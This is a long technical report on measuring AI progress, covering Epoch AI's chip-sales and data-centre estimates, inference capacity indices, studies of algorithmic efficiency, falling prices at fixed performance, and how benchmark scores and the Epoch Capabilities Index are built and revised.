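For example, Nvidia sold about 215,200 A100s, the model before the H100, in the third quarter of 2022, with an uncertainty interval of 165,500 to 279,500. An A100 has 32% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI counts these sales as about 67,900 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for all covered chips at more than 15 million H100e when the dataset launched in January 2026. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

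These totals count chips delivered, some of which don't yet have a building or a power connection. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, and it leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but some revisions have been larger. Epoch first estimated 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, then cut its estimate after Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million in February 2026. Another revision raised the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%, because Epoch decided that Google had moved to newer models sooner than previously estimated. A revision to the mix of models can therefore change the answer to a forecast question about H100e even when the number of chips barely changes.

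In a more recent example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster.

A rough version of this estimate needs only a few public figures. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Executives have said that custom chips make up 65–70% of such revenue, and the bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. These shares imply about $8.8 billion in TPU revenue, or about 730,000 chips at $12,000 each. Epoch's price range for the TPU v7, $9,800 to $14,700, alone widens the estimate to between 600,000 and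 900,000 chips.

The estimate also depends on how Broadcom's fiscal quarters, which end about two months before calendar quarters, are matched to the calendar. Most of July to September falls in its fourth fiscal quarter, for which it forecast revenue of $21.7 billion. Weighting the third and fourth fiscal quarters by their overlap with those months gives about 880,000 chips. Epoch's figure is between this result and the earlier one. If Epoch's usual margin of a factor of 1.5 in either direction applies, the true number is probably between 530,000 and 1.2 million chips, or 1.3 to 3 million H100e.

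### Data centres from satellite images

This method works badly for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI suspects that the low figure covers only chips made entirely within China. The data centers where the chips run are another source of evidence.

Researchers can estimate how many chips a data center holds from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units limit how much power the building can use. Dividing that limit by the power each chip needs gives the estimate. Epoch combines the images with permits and company statements, which can show the planned capacity or the type of chip.

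Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch uses details in images to estimate when each building started operating. It judged that Building 4 was operational in May 2026 because the structure was complete, coloured smears showed that cooling fans were turning, and cars were parked in front. In March, it had judged that the building was not yet running at full capacity because a crane was still over it and there was no water vapour above the cooling towers.

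The next step is partly a forecast. A local government announced that Building 2 had passed a completion stage around 23 September. Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers, so it expects the site to reach 104,000 H100e in December. For Building 6, due in early 2028, Epoch assumes room for 100,000 chips and 76% occupancy, the rate reported for the district. At full occupancy, the building would add about 49,000 H100e instead of 37,000.

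Epoch's data-centre estimates generally have an 80% interval of 1.5 times in either direction, so the interval for August's figure of 81,000 H100e is 54,000 to 122,000. According to its summary of the research, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.5 million H100e. The 7% seems to refer to Horinger's expected capacity in December, since August's figure would be 5.4%. If both sites have the usual margin of error and the errors are independent, the ratio could be from about 4% to 12%.

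Estimating a national or company total from single sites also requires an assumption about how many chips are elsewhere, and this is where the first Trainium2 estimate went wrong. Epoch estimated that two large Amazon sites held about a million of the chips, which fits Amazon's later total of 1.4 million, but it assumed that many more were elsewhere. Outside checks of the method are also scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and the US, and noted that there was no public assessment of what such images can and can't establish.

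### When speed is the wrong unit

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, which isn't always what limits a chip. An AI agent working through a long task builds up a long text of instructions, tool results and earlier steps. To avoid reprocessing this text at every step, the chip keeps intermediate calculations in memory, in a *KV cache*. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that memory can fill up while both the arithmetic circuits and the connection to memory are underused. Communication between chips is the next constraint, because the largest models are spread over many chips.

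In November 2026 Epoch published the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which takes all of this into account. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The assumed request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times on this index (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their top 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times.

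Most of the gap comes from Blackwell chips, which made up half of the 8-bit speed but 73% of the index. Compared with the H200, they have more memory, and Nvidia connects 72 of them in one rack instead of eight in one server. How large their advantage is depends on the measure:

| Measure | GB300 (a later Blackwell system) relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Top 8-bit speed per GPU | about 2.5 times |
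| Epoch's index, per GPU | 8 times |
| Agents served at once per GPU, in a test by Artificial Analysis | 41 times |
| Output per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's figure | up to 15 times |
| Output per megawatt with Kimi K3, Nvidia's figure | up to 80 times |

Wccftech reports the result of the third measure, 57.5 agents against 1.4. Artificial Analysis lets companies use the same software improvements in this test as in their real services, so the result reflects software as well as chips. The last two rows are NVIDIA's claims about its own products, but memory capacity plausibly explains the difference between them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Eight H200s have 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so the model has to be split across servers, with slower connections between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and fits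 in one server.

So Epoch's index depends heavily on the assumed workload, and a different model or a shorter text would give a different growth rate. It also leaves out software quality. When Epoch checked the index against Kimi K3 running on real GB300s, the chips delivered about half the predicted output. If every type of chip fell short by half, the growth rate would stay the same. But if only the newest chips did (the B300s and GB300s, which make up 47% of the index), growth would drop from 4.6 times to about 3.5, still well above 2.6.

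The gap ran the other way in an older study of hardware trends, which ALLPCB reproduces. The study found that chips' computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth had doubled about every four years. Over that period, a series based on speed would probably have overstated growth in the capacity to run large models.

H100-equivalents remain the better unit for questions about training compute, which is itself a count of operations. The IPI is a better measure of how many AI agents companies could run at once. A dataset should therefore store the number of chips of each model and calculate totals from those counts, so users can apply either unit, or a future one, to the same historical data.

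Neither growth rate is safe to extrapolate far. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity on the index as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold, so growth in the total will slow unless sales grow faster. Epoch also expects Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, to serve only about 2.2 times as many agents per GPU as the GB300, which serves eight times as many as the H200.

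## Algorithmic efficiency and the price of a fixed level of performance

A given result gets cheaper partly because chips improve and partly because algorithmic efficiency rises, which means that the result takes less compute. The term is a little misleading, because it also covers compute that developers save by choosing better training data.

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency only by comparing models that perform equally well, whereas a chip's speed is listed on its specification sheet. The result can change with the level of performance and the models compared, so published estimates of efficiency differ far more than estimates of chip prices do.

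### Measuring one task again and again

The simplest design is to choose a task, fix a level of performance and find out how much compute each new method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with ImageNet. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. For 79.1% of the images, the correct label had to be among the model's five best guesses. They trained later classifiers from public code, noted when each one matched AlexNet, and calculated:

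compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

By 2019, the EfficientNet model could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and did half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Small choices in training affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much a model adjusts its parameters at each stage of training, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

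The design also leaves out any efficiency gains made before someone first reached the target. Matching AlexNet with 2011 methods would presumably have taken far more compute than AlexNet used, but the measurement starts with AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought the 44-fold figure might strongly understate progress in image classification.

One of the two questions of this type on the 2023 list asks how many times the compute needed to train a 9-dan Go program will halve by 2026, 2030 or 2035. Hernandez and Brown found an eightfold efficiency gain in Go in about a year, or a doubling every four months. If that rate held from December 2023 to January 2030, the compute needed would halve 18 times, a 260,000-fold reduction. At the ImageNet rate, it would halve between four and five times, a reduction of about 24-fold. The Go rate is a poor basis for a forecast because it comes from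 one pair of programs by a single research group.

The other question, in *AI safety forecasting questions*, is how many times the "training time" for 85% accuracy on ImageNet will halve. Someone with ten times as many chips could cut the training time without improving the method, so the question needs to specify compute. It also counts only the model's best guess for each image, which makes 85% a much harder target than AlexNet-level accuracy.

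*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a forecasting tournament that used the AlexNet series to ask how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030. Hernandez and Brown's data end in 2019, so somebody would have to train more models to settle the question. Even then, a slowdown might only mean that researchers had lost interest in ImageNet.

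### Inferring efficiency from many models at once

Retraining old models is slow and expensive, so most later studies collect published results and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for computer vision in 2022. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.8 to 6).

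Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to text. They measured performance by *loss*, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a test text. They started from an equation that other researchers had fitted to language models:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss falls towards E.

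To bring in better methods, Ho and colleagues let every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

effective N = N × e^(n × years since the base year)

effective D = D × e^(d × years since the base year)

If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to n and d. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. For example, if better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

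The study found about 230 models with all the necessary information, published between 2012 and 2023, and kept at most three from any one paper. It tested how well around 90 versions of the equation predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), the source of the common figure of "about 3× a year".

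The choice of equation adds uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The fast end of that range would be a 256-fold gain each year.

They also extrapolated their rate to a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Nobody had trained an early design with enough compute to match a modern model, so the 22,000 figure comes from compounding smaller differences.

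Loss on a standard text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead used a capability score estimated statistically from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's summary, they scored around 200 models on about 40 benchmarks and found that the best models' scores rose by about 0.6 units a year. They then used training-compute data to estimate how much of the gain came from larger training runs, and attributed the rest to better software. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year.

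This kind of calculation depends heavily on how much a given increase in compute improves performance. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Gain in score from 10 times the compute | Growth in effective compute needed to explain 0.6 units a year | Share left for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units | 100 times a year | 20 times a year |
| 0.4 units | 32 times a year | 6 times a year |
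| 0.5 units | 16 times a year | 3 times a year |

A fairly small error in the first column is therefore enough to turn 6 times a year into 3 or 20.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a single score based on several benchmarks. For each score, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope for 2023–2025 was a 16-fold gain a year, and an average using the author's own weights for the scores was 60-fold.

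| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Models from | Central estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Up to November 2025 | 6× |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis's index | 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× |

Part of the gap arises because the estimates count different improvements. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while MIRI's estimate includes post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. Counting reasoning models as an efficiency gain is also defensible, but their savings in training compute require extra compute at inference.

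MIRI's figure is also for *catch-up* progress, meaning reductions in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that another developer has already reached. A follower can use *distillation*, training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This 33-fold reduction was possible only because BERT already existed. The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting how soon smaller developers will match today's best models, but it will overstate how much compute the leading developers save when building a model better than any before it.

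Benchmarks can also exaggerate the gain. One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought it reasonable that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16 to 26 times a year, but thought that rate too high for algorithmic progress. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, and more of the test questions end up in the training data.

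Lines through a handful of record-setting models are noisy as well. Epoch's review mentions fits of this type that gave an implausible rate of 30,000 times a year. Statistical fits use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study, for example, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill objected that they don't. The efficiency estimate is too low if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, because the fit then attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods, and it is too high if smaller developers are more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found, which would mean a doubling about every six years instead of every eight months.

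The estimates in Epoch's review have intervals that together run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The review's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 and a caveat that this guess might change from day to day. MIRI's estimate is 20 times over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. As a check, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did, with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The gain is probably several times a year, but anyone whose forecast needs a single number should run it with at least 2, 5 and 20.

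### Gains that depend on scale

Sevilla questioned whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, as the effective-compute formula implies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run.

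Most other improvements were small and saved about the same proportion at every size. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains from all the changes since the LSTM gave a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the savings reported in individual papers will therefore give a total that is too high.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier study. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been about 20-fold.

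This makes the growth rate depend on the old method used for comparison. For example, suppose a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers uses the same algorithm throughout, but each model is trained with more compute than the one before. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as the training runs get larger. Compared with dense Transformers, they stay about twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

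The 63% figure is based on training compute growing about 4.1-fold a year. If the gap between the two designs follows a power law and compute only doubles each year, measured efficiency grows about 27% a year instead. If compute stops growing, so does this part of efficiency. A forecaster who models a cap on training compute by setting compute growth to zero, but leaves efficiency growth at its old rate, will therefore underestimate the slowdown. Treating efficiency growth as independent of compute growth causes little error while compute stays on its trend, because past estimates of efficiency already include the gains from growing scale.

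The evidence for this objection is suggestive but not strong. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the result to modern scales means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better training data and post-training. Epoch's author thinks better data probably explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone can't explain.

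Published results don't settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the benefit of scale could change over time, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well as the version they chose. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team that supports Gundlach and colleagues. The review found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

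### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance is a separate series. It falls when methods improve, but also when chips get cheaper, competition increases or providers accept lower profit margins. In an early example from training, Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to match the ResNet-50 image classifier fell about tenfold in four years. In a public contest to train a model to the same accuracy cheaply, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware all contributed to the larger drop.

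The price per token is the easiest figure to collect for models that are already trained. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the token price for a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. But token prices are a poor way to compare models that need different numbers of tokens for the same task. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens to solve a problem, solving it costs five times as much.

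Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what each model costs to run through a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens it used, from Epoch's records, by the lowest price on offer, from old copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(price) = constant + b × transformed score + c × time

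The score term accounts for the higher price of better models, so c is the change in price at a fixed level of performance. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows the factor by which prices fell per year from April 2024 to late 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Models with downloadable weights | The same, after removing hardware gains |
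|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

The last two columns show how the researchers isolated algorithmic gains. Anyone with enough chips can run a model with downloadable weights, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Dividing the yearly fall in these prices by the yearly improvement in hardware prices leaves about a threefold improvement a year from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fell 30% a year. Epoch's more recent estimate of 49% growth in performance per dollar would still give about threefold.

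The selection of models matters more than the hardware adjustment. When Gundlach and colleagues included every downloadable model instead of only the best offers, the price of a fixed GPQA score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, which is less than hardware alone would explain. A buyer who always switches to the best offer sees the faster decline found in the main sample. But a model enters that sample only if it is cheaper or better than what came before, so some decline is built into the method.

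Their result is also far below Epoch's upper figure of 1,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to pricing whole benchmark runs instead of tokens, including more models, and starting in April 2024, a year later than Epoch. Prices may have dropped unusually fast in the year they left out. A window of about 18 months is short enough for one round of price cuts to change the trend. For middling GPQA scores, they saw a sudden drop among proprietary models that downloadable ones didn't match, which suggests that competition caused it rather than better technology. The rate of decline varied with performance, from a factor of 31 a year for the highest GPQA scores to 1.7 for the lowest.

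Price per benchmark run still does not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Erol and colleagues instead used the *cost-of-pass*, the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If each attempt costs $1 and half succeed, the cost-of-pass is $2. It fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and by a factor of 3.2 a year on another.

The cost of running a typical new model through these benchmarks stayed flat or rose over the same months, because newer models are larger and reason for longer, so AI does not necessarily get cheaper to use in practice. Running SWE-bench Verified on some of these models cost thousands of dollars. The fixed-performance series is needed to forecast when AI will do a particular job at a given price, but a forecast of what companies will pay for the best available model should use that model's price, which can rise while the fixed-performance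 series falls.

### What a maintained efficiency series would need

All of these estimates come from data collected only once. Optimisation software, which companies use for problems such as scheduling, provides an example of a long series. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark that tested successive commercial releases on 1,892 real problems, using the same hardware throughout. Speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. The benchmark's designer was chief executive of a company that sold one of the programs, so he had a reason to show rapid progress, but anyone with the old releases and the problems could in principle repeat the test.

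For language models, the equivalent would be to keep one old training method unchanged as a reference and, every year, train models with both that method and the best published one. Each method would need to be used at several sizes because of the scale problem, and all the models would need to be tested on the same text, which had never appeared in any training data. The collector should measure loss per character instead of per token, because models divide text into tokens differently, and should publish each value with the compute level and the reference method.

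Such a project would need about $31,000 of computing a year to train two methods at both 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. This assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, which puts each smaller run at about $1,400 and each larger one at about $14,000. A realistic computing budget might be several times higher, because LSTMs use modern chips less efficiently and finding good settings for each method takes many extra runs. The project would also need at least one skilled researcher. These runs would be enough to check directly at 10²² FLOP what Gundlach and colleagues could only extrapolate. The results would be weak evidence about frontier models, whose training runs are tens of thousands of times larger and whose best methods are secret.

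A cheaper option is to keep refitting the statistical estimates as developers release new models. Each entry needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of training compute. Since the largest developers no longer publish enough to estimate compute well, the series would mostly track developers of downloadable models. The collector should label distilled models so that users can calculate the rate with and without them.

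A price series is the easiest to start, but old prices are hard to recover. Gundlach and colleagues relied on the Internet Archive, where many of the pages they wanted failed to load. A collector could save every provider's prices once a month, run a fixed sample of tasks on each new model, and record the tokens used and the number of tasks completed. Later users could then calculate the price per token, per attempt or per completed task for any period.

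## Benchmark scores and the scales that combine them

Any series on the cost of a fixed level of performance needs a measure of performance, and forecasters mostly use benchmark scores. But a single benchmark rarely gives more than a year or two of useful values. At first every model scores close to zero, so the scores don't show which models are close to solving the problems. Then scores rise quickly. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark is *saturated*, and even a better model can't score much higher.

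FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, while the corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026 has 43. Epoch had found errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. When an answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. In a bad case, these errors would have made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right. A perfect model would then have scored 58%, and the 5% from 2025 would be equivalent to about 9% on the sound problems.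 Even then, most of the rise to 97.6% would reflect real improvement.

Errors matter much more near the top of a scale. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs that developers long used to compare coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct repair every time might score only about 84%.

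A model could do better than that by producing the specific fix that the tests expect. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would help them produce those fixes. A rise from 84% to 90% could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

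### What to record beside a score

A score is hard to interpret later unless the collector also records:

- the version of the problem set, and how many problems counted towards the score
- the *harness*, the software that gives the model each problem, supplies its tools and manages its memory
- the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, and the number of attempts
- the cost and time per problem
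- who ran the test, and who could change or block the results

Even the number of problems behind a score can be unclear. Solving 42 of FrontierMath's 43 Tier 4 problems would give 97.7%, and solving 41 of 42 would give 97.6%. Astra's score may exclude one problem or be an average over several attempts.

The harness can make a much larger difference. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works from.

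The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, so a collector who entered 99.9% as the next value would record an improvement in software as progress in models. The higher score is still worth keeping because it shows roughly what a developer can get from the model with software built for it. A forecasting question about ARC-AGI-3 has to specify which of the two scores counts.

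In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra at a setting labelled "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the test, so Fable's score on the full set could vary by up to 7.4 points depending on how it would have done on them, which is more than Astra's lead.

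Time and cost per task can change more from one model to the next than the score does. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A dataset with only the scores would show the gain of about seven points but not that the time per task had nearly halved.

It also matters who controlled the published result. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. These are still outside evaluations, but a collector should note these conditions next to the result.

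### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Evaluators can switch to harder tests without starting a new series, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that the index can compare two models even if they were never given the same test.

The method comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues. It gives every model one number for its capability, and every benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. The *odds* of a score are the share of marks a model gets divided by the share it misses, so a score of 80% has odds of 4. The method assumes that each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor, and that the odds are even when capability equals difficulty. This gives

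odds = e^(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A score is odds ÷ (1 + odds), so

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the *logistic function*. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that stays close to 0 for very negative x, passes through one half at x = 0 and flattens out just below 1. These are the three stages that a benchmark goes through as models improve.

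A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 points of capability. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same rise takes 13 points. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, WeirdML would remain informative for about two and a half years and ARC-AGI for about eleven months.

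The next table has made-up scores for three models on two tests. Model A has no score on the new test, and model C has none on the old one.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | | 73% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and the old test's difficulty 0. Reversing the formula gives

capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

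For scores of 50%, 88%, 27% and 73%, the right-hand side is about 0, 2, −1 and 1. So A's capability is 0 and B's is 2. B is one unit below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. C is one unit above it, at 4. We can place C four units above A only because B took both tests.

The scale still has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. So would multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10. Fixing the capabilities of two models sets both the zero and the unit. If A is set at 110 and B at 130, one original unit becomes 10 points and C is at 150. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

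The example also shows how one bad score can distort other estimates. Suppose that B had been trained on some of the new test's problems and scored 50% instead of 27%. The new test would then look easier, with a difficulty of 2 instead of 3, and C would drop from 150 to 140 even though its own score was not inflated. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so a single inflated score distorts the estimates less. Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together.

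Epoch refits all the values when new results arrive, so a model's index value can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch has published both 166 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, and a one-point difference could decide a close forecasting question.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity follows from the formula's assumption about the odds, and nobody has an independent measure to check it against. The index is useful for judging whether progress has sped up, but readers can't tell from a value of 170 alone what a model can do.

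### The revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the index. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch did this to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. The logistic formula and the anchors are unchanged.

The older approach used the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. The Bayesian version generates thousands of sets that are plausible given the scores. A model's index is its average capability across those sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

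A user can compare two models by counting the sets in which one is ahead of the other. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because if both models took the same tests, an error in the tests' estimated difficulty moves both scores up or down together. The intervals could overlap a good deal even though one model is ahead in nearly every set.

The new model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. For example, a benchmark whose scores typically vary by 10 points around an expected score of 50% would vary by 6 points around 90%. The anchor models have no uncertainty because their positions on the scale are fixed. Any uncertainty about the true distance between them instead widens the intervals of all the other models, especially those far from the anchors. If the true distance were 10% smaller, a model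 at 174 would move up by almost three points.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This excludes poorly tested models, but it could leave a very strong new model without a value until someone runs it on harder tests.

The formula for the noise can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch records them as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on this choice. At the noise level from the previous example, if Epoch recorded perfect scores as 99.99% instead, a perfect score would be about 80 times stronger evidence that the model's expected score was 98% rather than 90%. Yet a test with a few hundred questions is too short to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%. The problem will affect the strongest models most, since they get the most perfect scores.

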